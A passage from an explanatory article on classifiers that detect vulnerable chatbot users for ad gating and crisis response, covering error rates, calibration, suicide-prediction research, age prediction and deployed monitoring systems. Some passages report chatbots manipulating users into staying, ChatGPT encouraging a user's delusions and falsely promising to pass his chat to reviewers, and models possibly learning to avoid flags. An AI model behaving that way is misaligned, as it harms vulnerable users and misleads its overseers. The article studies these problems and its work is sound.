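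OpenAI's April decision to allow ads alongside medical and financial advice partly supports her, but the more detailed November policy shows that not every change has favored advertisers.

Hitzig considers ads a legitimate source of revenue and doesn't call for a ban, but she objects to letting the company that profits from them write and rewrite the rules. She also worries about excluding people who can't pay, since top chatbot subscriptions cost $200 to $250 a month. One of her proposals is a surcharge on businesses that use AI in place of skilled workers, which would subsidize access for everyone else. Another is a board of independent experts and user representatives with binding authority over which conversational data a company may use for ads. A third is to place users' data in a trust or cooperative legally required to act in their interests. A gate could fit into such a system, and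 the board could presumably set its threshold.

### Judging the model's replies

The farewell study judged apps by what they wrote and required no information about users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, by researchers at Microsoft, develops a similar approach into a monitoring method. An affectionate reply may be harmless to one user and deepen another's isolation. The effect depends on the user's circumstances and on what builds up over many exchanges, and a single exchange rarely shows either. But the model's replies are fully visible, and developers can change them more directly than any other part of the conversation.

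The researchers therefore score replies for eight behaviors that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. Four are claims to have human traits: consciousness, a life history, a body, and emotions. The others are encouraging attachment, offering the chatbot as a substitute for people, promising unconditional agreement, and helping the user invade someone's privacy. A chatbot that begs the user to stay, saying it enjoys their company, is encouraging attachment, so a detector for these behaviors could catch some of the manipulative farewells without anyone having to decide whether the user is lonely.

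Labeled examples of these behaviors are scarce, so the researchers generated their own. They used software to write prompts and scenarios designed to elicit each behavior, ran them on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and obtained 47,062 usable replies. A judge model then checked each reply three times for each of the eight behaviors, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 373,873 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. A human annotator labeled a sample of 2,959, and the judge model's labels matched 92.4% of the human labels.

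Asking a language model about every reply is expensive, so the researchers also built a two-stage detector. A simple statistical classifier first screens each reply, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in the data used to set it. The language model then judges only the replies the classifier selects, and the detector flags a reply only if the model agrees. The table gives averages over the eight behaviors on replies the human labeled.

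| Detector | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Judge calls avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple classifier alone | 76% | 74% | 100% |
| Language model alone | 80% | 78% | 0% |
| Both in sequence | 86% | 76% | 73% |

The two-stage detector misses about one case in four. Its flags are usually right, but the researchers tested it on replies that contained many positive cases. In ordinary traffic, where the behaviors are rarer, a larger share of flags would probably be wrong, for the same reason most flags were wrong in the made-up product. The researchers also ran the detector on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations with older GPT models. It avoided 97.1% of calls to the language-model judge and flagged 1.5% of replies. The judge alone flagged only 0.4%, which is puzzling because the two-stage detector should flag nothing that the judge rejects.

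The most useful result may be that these behaviors accumulate. In 705 conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion, after a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times likelier than usual to do the same. A monitor that follows the whole conversation could detect such a run, while a single flag would mean little.

Some participants in the debate over EU law also want regulators to focus on conduct. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data-policy think tank, recommends defining more precisely which unfair or manipulative practices cause harm, and warns that parallel data rules could undermine privacy.

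*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* proposes a way to monitor models and leaves what to do about detections to future work. It has two gaps as a replacement for gates. Steering a user toward a purchase is not among its eight behaviors. And a loan ad is the same whoever sees it, so inspecting ChatGPT's answer can't show that the reader is behind on the rent. If harm depends on the user, as the paper argues, that is also a reason to want to know something about the user. An operator could use both methods, since judging the model's conduct works best for behavior that is suspect in almost any conversation, and a gate works best for behavior that is fine for most people but bad for some.

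### Not inferring vulnerability at all

A more accurate classifier would answer many complaints about gates, but it would strengthen the privacy objection, because the operator would know more about its users. To find one grieving user, an operator has to examine everyone's conversations and draw conclusions about their health, money and relationships.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, puts health data in a special category that companies may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. A flag for severe mental distress very likely counts as health data. A flag for debt or loneliness often wouldn't, although a lender or a companion app might find it just as useful.

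The proposed Digital Fairness Act avoids pushing companies toward such inferences. It would extend the Digital Services Act's bans on profiling-based ads that target minors or use sensitive data from online platforms to other companies. It would also ban some harmful personalized pricing when the company is reasonably certain that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. As with the existing rule on minors, companies would not have to process extra personal data to identify these people, which protects privacy but gives companies a reason not to find out. The bans are narrower than they first appear, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising omits it.

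Digital-rights groups also worry about what else a company could do with the information. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) describes an online economy in which companies use profiling to "exploit any vulnerability for commercial gain". With a small change to the code, a financial-distress score used to switch off loan ads could instead identify the people most likely to accept a loan. Users would have to trust the operator not to do this.

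Classifying users as vulnerable can also offend their dignity. Helberger and colleagues cite critics who find it stigmatizing and patronizing to single out vulnerable groups, and others who fear that consumer protection will come to look like something only "the weak" need. A widow shopping for a kitchen table may not want a company to decide that grief has made her unfit to see a furniture ad. She would probably never find out, because she couldn't tell whether the gate had removed an ad or no advertiser had bought one.

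Switching off ads for a flagged user without telling them does them almost no harm. Secrecy is more serious when the flag changes the chatbot's manner. Someone who depends on a companion chatbot might find it suddenly colder, without knowing why or that there was a decision they could contest. Telling them would be fairer, but a notice that the company considers them emotionally dependent could also hurt.

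Where ads are concerned, supporters of gating can fairly reply that even without a gate, ChatGPT's ad system would process the user's mention of an eviction notice to choose an ad. The gate adds little surveillance and prevents a use of the information that most people would resent. An operator can reduce the remaining risk by using the classifier's score for only one conversation and then deleting the score. A critic who still objects should probably ask the operator to stop using conversations to choose ads, which would protect everyone without a classifier.

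The privacy objection is stronger against a product that doesn't otherwise analyze its users' chats, because the gate would introduce the surveillance. Even so, the operator of such a product may not be able to avoid classification entirely. California's SB 243, for example, in effect requires companion chatbots to recognize suicidal thoughts.

### What would decide between these views

The objection from dignity would survive even a perfect classifier. Most of the other disagreements depend on questions of fact:

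- How many vulnerable users does the classifier miss, and how many others does it flag? NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* doubts that a language model can tell what counts as a "sensitive topic" among billions of personal questions. Many misses would strengthen the case for a ban.
- Do these systems work as well in daily use as in tests, where researchers choose the examples?
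- What happens to people just below the threshold, and would a graded response serve them better than a switch?
- Can users learn to avoid the flag or set it off? A rule that applies to everyone gives them nothing to evade.
- If a gate switches off a training reward, does the model learn to treat vulnerable users well, or to keep its conversations from being flagged? Some experiments have produced assistants that exploit the distress users disclose.
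- Will an operator that loses money on every flag keep trying to detect vulnerable users? If not, the gate needs outside control of the kind Hitzig proposes, or a rule that doesn't depend on detection.

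## How many vulnerable users a classifier misses and how many others it flags

The calculations so far used invented base rates. The best real figures for the most serious vulnerability states are estimates OpenAI published in October 2025. They are far below 2%, at about 0.15% of weekly users for suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment, and 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these estimates might "change materially" and doesn't appear to have published newer ones.

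OpenAI also added a footnote explaining that unsafe conversations are hard to count because they are rare. To catch a useful share of them, it has to tolerate some false positives. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The same difficulty affects the estimates. Suppose OpenAI had simply counted flags and found that 0.15% of users had one. If its classifier flagged no ordinary users but missed half of the vulnerable ones, the true share would be 0.3%. If it caught 90% of vulnerable users but also flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, the true share would be less than 0.06%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, though it hasn't described how. The 0.15% is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

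### A good classifier and a rare state

Take a million users, of whom 1,500 are vulnerable, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity. It catches 1,350 of them and misses 150. The number of false alarms depends on its specificity:

| Specificity | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 93% |

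Increasing specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten false alarms. Doing this just by raising the classifier's threshold would also lower its sensitivity, so the operator needs a better classifier or more information about each user.

On a product with 800 million weekly users, a classifier with 99% specificity would produce about 9 million flags a week, of which 8 million would be wrong. It would still miss 120,000 vulnerable people.

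The figures also depend on what the classifier judges. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so if the same classifier judged single messages, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. False alarms also accumulate. A user who has 20 conversations a month, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has about an 18% chance of at least one (if the errors are independent). This hardly matters if a flag only removes the ads from one conversation, but if a single flag marks the whole account, the operator would soon be treating a large part of its ordinary users as vulnerable.

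### When a doubtful flag is worth raising

A classifier that is wrong 88% of the time sounds useless, but whether it is depends on what happens after a flag. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular user is vulnerable, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Raising the flag has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, because it does harm only if the user is not vulnerable. Leaving the user alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The flag is worth raising when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to

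$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If losing an ad costs one cent and missing a vulnerable user costs $5, the operator should remove the ad whenever the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds about 0.2%, or one in 500. Both costs are invented, and real estimates should include the costs to users. An operator that counted only its own lost revenue would choose a higher threshold.

With these costs, the classifier with 99% specificity prevents $6,750 of harm and loses about $100 worth of ads, but it flags too few users. If the operator lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 95%, the gate catches 90 more vulnerable users and flags 39,940 more of the others. The additional flags prevent $450 of harm for $399 in lost ads. The gate is therefore slightly better than before, even though fewer than 3% of all its flags are now correct.

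A threshold of 0.2% is also close to the base rate of 0.15%. If the operator knows nothing about a user, showing the ad is barely the right decision. Any evidence at least a third more common among vulnerable users than among others would make removing it the better choice. If the gate also covered psychosis and emotional attachment, the base rate would be above 0.2%. Assuming each miss did the same harm, the operator should then remove the ad by default and show it only with some evidence that the user was fine.

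The same rule gives a much higher threshold for crisis intervention. If a mistaken police visit does a quarter as much harm as a justified one prevents, the threshold is 20%. Sending the police in response to every flag would then do more harm than good with the classifier that has 99% specificity, but more good than harm with 99.9% specificity.

$C_{FN}$ should include only the harm that the response would have prevented. A miss in a crisis can mean a death, but that doesn't by itself justify an enormous $C_{FN}$ and a tiny threshold, because a police visit won't prevent every death and may make some situations worse. Likewise, the $5 for a missed ad covers only the harm the ad might do to a suicidal user, not all the danger that person is in.

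A system can remove ads from a flagged conversation without human review. When a flag could lead to a call to the police, a human reviewer can filter out false alarms first, but that means someone has to read the flagged conversations. OpenAI's team for this is very small and is falling behind, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

The rule requires scores that match real frequencies. If a classifier gives a group of users a score of 0.2%, about one in 500 of them should be vulnerable. Statisticians call this *calibration*, and developers often neglect it. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and found that developers had assessed calibration for only 15. For 41 models, the developers had artificially balanced the training data, for example by duplicating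 the rare cases, and they adjusted only one of those models back to the real base rate. A model trained on half vulnerable and half ordinary users may give a 50% score to someone whose true probability is 0.15%. An operator can correct for this if it knows the real base rate, but it has only rough estimates for vulnerability states.

### The poor record of suicide prediction

The classifier in the example is probably more accurate than a real one would be. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, its *positive likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, $s/(1-c)$, is 90. This means the classifier is 90 times as likely to flag a vulnerable user as any other user.

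*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies and found ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. The algorithms used data such as health records and insurance claims to predict who would die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% for suicide and a specificity of 95%. They missed more than half of the people who died by suicide, and only about 6% of the people they flagged died that way. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, only one flag in a thousand would be correct even with a ratio of 10.

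For self-harm, case-control studies found a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 46% in cohort studies. A case-control study compares people already known to have harmed themselves with people who haven't, often in equal numbers. Spittal and colleagues point out that this design tends to overestimate accuracy and makes a rare outcome look common. An operator would make the same mistake if it tested its classifier on a hand-picked set of obvious crises and obviously ordinary chats.

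Earlier reviews were no more encouraging. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), led by Bradley Belsher, covered 64 models and more than 14 million people, according to HCPLive. For most of the models, fewer than 1% of the people flagged as at risk died by suicide, according to SMI Adviser, a resource for clinicians.

Stricter thresholds flag fewer people wrongly but miss more of those at risk. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental-health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts, but only 5.4% of the patients in that group made an attempt within 90 days. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* flagged only the top 1% of similar visits. About 11% of those flags were correct, but they caught only 18% of the attempts.

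Experienced clinicians don't seem to be much better at this. *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, measured how often a clinician's assessment would rank a patient who later attempted suicide above one who didn't. Guessing would do so half the time. The clinicians' assessments did so 67% of the time for attempts within a month and 60% of the time for attempts within six months.

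Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms' accuracy is "too low to be useful for screening". They recommend that hospitals offer every patient treated for self-harm a needs assessment and effective follow-up care, which is similar to protecting all users instead of only those a classifier flags. Seyedsalehi and colleagues are more hopeful. They found five models that predicted well on new data, but all the studies that developed models, and all but two of the tests on new data, were at high risk of bias.

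A chatbot's gate has an easier task than the medical models in one respect, because it detects a state that the user may have just described, while they predict what someone will do months from now. "My mother died on Sunday" is much better evidence of grief than anything in an insurance record. Results from suicide prediction are therefore a poor guide to how well a gate recognizes open disclosures, but a better guide to what happens when an operator tries to infer a hidden state from indirect signs, such as late-night use or a change in tone.

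Even a classifier as weak as the medical ones would justify removing ads. With 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would flag 675 vulnerable people and 49,925 others among the million users. Only 1.3% of its flags would be correct, but that is more than six times the 0.2% threshold.

The weak gate's 825 misses are a bigger problem than its wrong flags, because they strengthen the case for a ban. If a lost ad costs one cent, a ban becomes better than this gate once a miss costs more than about $11.50. For the gate with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the threshold is about $66. So when the gated behavior is an ad, critics would have a stronger argument if they focused on how many people the gate misses and how much an ad can hurt them, rather than on the number of wrong flags.

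False alarms may also be less wasteful than they seem. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* found that most of the patients it wrongly flagged had many strong risk factors, and it recommended reaching out to them anyway. A user the gate wrongly flags as suicidal may well be miserable too, and may be better off without the ad.

By the same reasoning, low-cost help can be worthwhile. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which contacting patients and following up with them could be cost-effective even if the test used to select them had a sensitivity of only 17%, as long as its specificity was 95%. They add that such a test misses most of the people who could have benefited.

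### Who decides that a user is vulnerable

These error rates depend on human labels, and even experts disagree about those. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental-health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the replies were undesirable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the experts' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

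The raters were judging replies, which they could read in full. Judging whether a user has an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot might well be harder, because the rater sees only what the user chose to type.

When few users are vulnerable, even a low rate of labeling errors can badly distort a classifier's measured miss rate. Suppose human raters correctly label all 1,500 vulnerable users but also mislabel 0.5% of the others as vulnerable. That adds 4,993 wrong labels, more than three times the number of correct ones. A perfect classifier would then appear to miss 77% of the users labeled vulnerable, and training it to match those labels would make it worse. Having several raters check each positive label helps but costs more.

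Misses are especially hard to measure. An operator can check its false alarms by reading the conversations it flagged, but to find its misses it has to read conversations it didn't flag, nearly all of which are ordinary. If 0.15% of users are vulnerable, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points would take roughly 138 vulnerable users, and finding them by random sampling would mean reading the chats of about 92,000 people. The operator could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from users with scores just below the threshold, but it could then overlook vulnerable people with very low scores. Either way, employees or contractors would read a lot of private conversations.

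This may be part of the reason OpenAI publishes other numbers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model scores 0.926 on mental health and 0.976 on emotional reliance, up from 0.273 and 0.507. These scores are the shares of replies, on deliberately difficult test cases, that did not break OpenAI's rules. They don't measure sensitivity, since a model could score well by being careful with everyone, without recognizing a single vulnerable user. For the same reason, a high score is little evidence that an ad system would have flagged those conversations.

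OpenAI has since tested the summaries it uses to carry safety context from one conversation to another. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These scores are encouraging, but they don't measure how many people the system should have written a summary for and didn't.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

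Overall sensitivity can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of vulnerable users who write in English but only 60% of those who write in another language, and one user in ten writes in that other language. If vulnerability is equally common in both groups, the overall sensitivity is 87%, but the classifier misses vulnerable users in the smaller group four times as often as those who write in English.

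OpenAI doesn't break down its estimates by language or country, so nobody outside the company can tell whether ChatGPT has such a gap. But the company drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries, which should help it recognize expressions of distress that an American rater might miss.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed suicide prediction models and found that 64% of the models and validation tests used data from the United States, while only 6% used data from outside North America, Europe and Australia. Of the 29 tests on new data, 26 used American data. The models may work well in other countries, but few studies have tested them there.

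### Age prediction

The best-documented errors in a deployed gate come from OpenAI's age prediction. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Around 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT every week, so that rate would mean about 12 million misclassified minors. OpenAI told the Journal that its system meets industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

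The figure may be out of date. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says the rate was about 12% "at times", which suggests it varied. OpenAI has since continued to develop the system, but its help page still says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults, some of them paying subscribers, who had been put in the teen version. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions about topics that interest teenagers could all make an adult more likely to be flagged. If so, these errors too would affect some people more than others. Nurses who work night shifts and teachers who prepare lessons with ChatGPT, for instance, would be flagged more often.

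OpenAI hasn't published the share of adults it misclassifies as minors, but wrong flags are a much smaller problem here than for suicidal users because minors make up a larger share of users. If 100 million of a billion users are under 18, then at 88% sensitivity and a hypothetical 99% specificity, the system would correctly flag 88 million minors and wrongly flag 9 million adults, so about 91% of its flags would be right. At 95% specificity, it would wrongly flag 45 million adults, and 66% of its flags would be right.

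Misses can also distort what a company knows about its vulnerable users. In October, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If OpenAI calculated these figures from the accounts it treats as belonging to teenagers, they leave out teenagers it mistakes for adults. The system presumably missed those teenagers because they use ChatGPT more like adults do, so they may behave differently from the teenagers it counted.

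The harm from a 12% miss rate depends on what the flag switches off. For ads, it means some teenagers see ads meant for adults. For the erotic chats that OpenAI planned to allow adults, the same error could have exposed millions of minors to sexual content. The company's council of outside wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they thought minors would get access to it. OpenAI postponed the feature in March 2026. The Decoder reported that internal concerns and technical challenges were among the reasons.

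By the cost rule, an operator shouldn't use the same age threshold for ads and erotica. A small chance that a user is 15 might be acceptable for a furniture ad but not for erotica. A threshold strict enough for erotica would require many adults to prove their age, and some would rather leave. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who threatened to cancel their subscription and close their account if OpenAI demanded a selfie.

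## What crisis-detection and moderation systems have done in use

Outsiders rarely learn a figure like the 12% miss rate for age prediction. Since at least 2014, charities and companies have run systems that look for people in crisis, but they mostly publish how many people they flagged or how quickly someone responded. Those figures show that a system was running, but not how many of its flags were wrong or how many people it missed.

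Nearly all of these systems respond to a flag by adding something, such as a helpline number, a counselor or a police visit, rather than switching off commercial or engagement goals. Their record is useful evidence about how detection works in practice and what organizations do with a flag, but it offers little evidence about whether a company stops selling to someone it has flagged.

### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

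Facebook began using AI to look for suicidal thoughts in posts and live videos in 2017. According to Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018), its engineers started with keywords, which couldn't separate real distress from a joke about too much homework, then moved to classifiers trained on posts users had reported. One classifier scored a post's text and another scored the comments below it, because a friend asking "Are you OK?" suggests the danger is real. Another algorithm combined these scores with details such as the time of day. Posts with a high enough score went to human reviewers. If a reviewer thought the person was at risk, Facebook showed that person support options the next time they opened the site, and in serious cases it could contact the authorities.

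An early version of Facebook's suicide-prevention classifier sent reviewers too many harmless posts. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that the team solved this by taking its examples of harmless posts from those that people had reported as worrying but reviewers had judged safe, rather than from everything on Facebook. An operator building a classifier to switch off ads for vulnerable users could do the same, since a classifier learns little about grief from conversations on unrelated topics.

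Facebook trained its classifier on posts that someone had reported, so the classifier may mainly recognize distress that friends already notice. Worried comments also raised a post's score, which probably made the system less likely to flag someone whose posts nobody answered. Facebook conceded that the system missed some suicidal posts but gave no miss rate.

Facebook did publish activity figures. Its *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported over 100 wellness checks in a month, in which first responders visit or contact someone. In September 2018, Card put the total at over 1,000. Two months later, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, cited 3,500 reports in a year, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). That is about ten a day, not counting Europe, where Facebook had not deployed the system. The jump from 1,000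 to 3,500 may mean the two figures count different things.

Facebook wouldn't disclose how many of those cases were real emergencies. Davis told NPR that too much detail about the system could help people game it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the signals secret, but publishing an error rate would do little to help anyone evade the classifier. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal researcher, wanted the data partly because fear of a police visit might stop people from talking openly about suicide.

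Facebook earns its money from advertising, but neither Card nor the engineers mention any change to the ads shown to flagged users. Marks's law-review article, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), lists the transfer of sensitive data to advertisers among the risks of suicide prediction.

### Samaritans Radar

The British charity Samaritans had already learned how much it matters who receives a flag. It launched Samaritans Radar on October 29, 2014, and suspended it nine days later. The app emailed people who had signed up when an account they followed on Twitter posted a worrying phrase. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* lists "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to" among the phrases and reports that some users mocked the app's false alarms.

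Samaritans Radar scanned people's tweets without their consent and without notifying them. At first, only organizations could ask to be excluded. Samaritans later let individuals opt out too, but they had to know about the app to do so, as Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* recounts. Critics feared that bullies and stalkers would use the alerts to learn when their targets were most vulnerable, and that people would censor themselves on a site where they had found support.

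Samaritans closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data. The app had not run long enough to show whether its alerts helped anyone. The most serious objection was that it could alert a stalker when their target was vulnerable, and a more accurate classifier would have done this more reliably. An ad gate avoids this problem as long as the flag stays inside the ad system and is used only to remove ads.

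### Crisis lines that reorder the queue

A crisis line that can't answer everyone can use a flag to decide whom to answer first. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*.

Crisis Text Line, which offers counseling by text message, labels people at high risk "code orange" and moves them to the front of the queue. The organization says in Caring Magazine that it could identify over 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts from their first three messages. When traffic rose fourfold in the two days after an election, it responded to high-risk texters in 39 seconds on average.

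Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that a later version of the system distinguished texters at imminent risk from others with 90.2% accuracy. On more than 45,000 new conversations, it produced 52% fewer false alarms than the old version and had a 13% lower miss rate. These numbers are more informative than Facebook's, but they leave out the most important one, the share of high-risk texters the system missed. If the old version missed 20% of them, the new one missed about 17%, and if the old one missed half, the new one missed about 43%. The accuracy figure doesn't show the miss rate either, because if one texter in ten were at imminent risk, a system that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

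Crisis Text Line can measure how often it fails to flag texters at risk. Counselors talk with every texter who reaches them, flagged or not, about how they are, and then record the texter's level of risk in a survey. The organization can compare that record with the flag. A company that switches off ads for flagged users has no such routine check on the users it doesn't flag.

When Crisis Text Line wrote *Detecting Crisis*, the system read only the opening messages, so it could not respond to someone who started with small talk and disclosed the danger later. Its errors are fairly mild because a flag changes only how long people wait. Someone the system misses still gets a counselor, though perhaps too late, and a false alarm makes others wait slightly longer. People make any more drastic decisions. *Text Psychometrics*, a study that used the service's data, describes how counselors ask about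 suicidal thoughts, plans, means and timing, and bring in a supervisor if the risk is high. The supervisor may call emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and can't agree on a plan to stay safe.

Other services have copied the idea with good results. A system called CMD-1 cut waiting times from 10 hours to under 10 minutes, according to Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises*. This is probably the clearest success of such a system in use. The service already had trained staff ready to answer, and the flag only had to direct them to the right message.

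### School monitoring software

About 1,500 US school districts use Gaggle, software that scans what students write on school accounts for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that vendors closely guard their false-alarm rates, but the AP obtained data from Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Over 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

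By that count, more than a third of the alerts were right, a far higher share than for the suicide-prediction models. But Gaggle scans for many kinds of trouble, including violence and nudity, while the models were built to predict a rare event months ahead. Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The data contain only incidents that Gaggle flagged, so they can't show how many threats it missed.

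Responses to flags varied widely. Lawrence called students from a photography class to the principal's office because the software had flagged their pictures as nudity, and later adjusted the settings. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Some of those may have saved a child's life, but a lawyer told the AP that many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic.

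In Tennessee, Gaggle's software flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl made in a chat with friends. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. The police arrested her that morning, and her mother says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". The software worked roughly as its makers intended, and the harm came from arresting a student over a flag, when such flags are often wrong.

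Monitoring also creates a store of sensitive material. The Independent reports that when reporters asked one district in Washington State about its alerts, the district accidentally gave them almost 3,500 unredacted student documents with no password protection. The Knight Institute, which has challenged school surveillance in court, cites the AP's finding that no independent research has confirmed the industry's claims to have saved thousands of lives.

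### Claude's banner and ChatGPT's reviewers

Anthropic responds to flags much more gently. A small classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai and shows a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. Users can dismiss the banner for about two hours. Anthropic states that the classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm, so a novelist may see the banner too. In *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Anthropic explains, "We'd rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity to help". A low threshold makes sense here because the response is so mild.

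Anthropic has not published the classifier's miss rate or false-alarm rate alongside this description. Its figures cover Claude's replies, which could be appropriate even if the banner never appeared. In tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. Anthropic also had the model take over real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, and it responded appropriately in 91% of them.

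Claude carries no ads, so Anthropic has nothing commercial to switch off when the banner appears. The closest thing to a gate is Anthropic's rule that Claude.ai users must be adults. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review. Anthropic disables the account, and so loses a customer, if it confirms that the user is a minor.

When ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

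For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks tried to report this, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation to OpenAI for review. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes more than a million words of the transcripts and finds that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. This shows that software could recognize this behavior and suggests that detection wasn't the only problem, though the analysis doesn't establish which tools OpenAI was running on the chats at the time.

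OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others and that can ban accounts. When users express suicidal intent, ChatGPT automatically directs them to professional help, according to the same post. According to a Pulitzer Center story, OpenAI's reviewers are overstretched and reach the most disturbing chats too late to help. Such delays would undermine a crisis response that depends on human review, but they matter less for a system that turns off ads when a classifier flags a user, because it doesn't need a reviewer.

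More recently, OpenAI has tried to recognize danger that builds up slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. It doesn't give the rates before and after, so the improvement could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Even those rates wouldn't show how often ChatGPT misses danger among real users, because OpenAI tested it on conversations designed to be difficult.

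### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed independent evidence comes from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August 2026 launch of the teen version and half after it. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers then counted what ChatGPT offered in reply to those 201:

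| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed about a quarter of warranted referrals. Its performance varied greatly by topic. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource both before and after the launch. For depression, the share that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Yet ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts, none of which needed one, so moving a single threshold couldn't fix both the missed referrals and the unnecessary ones.

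Common Sense Media cautions that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the decline. Also, the testers were not teenagers in crisis. But the test has an advantage over OpenAI's published figures because experts outside the company decided which messages needed help before seeing any replies.

The parental alerts did worse. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and held conversations with explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none of the linked parent accounts received an alert. The only four alerts came from two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The two after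 the launch came within an hour of testing on the topic.

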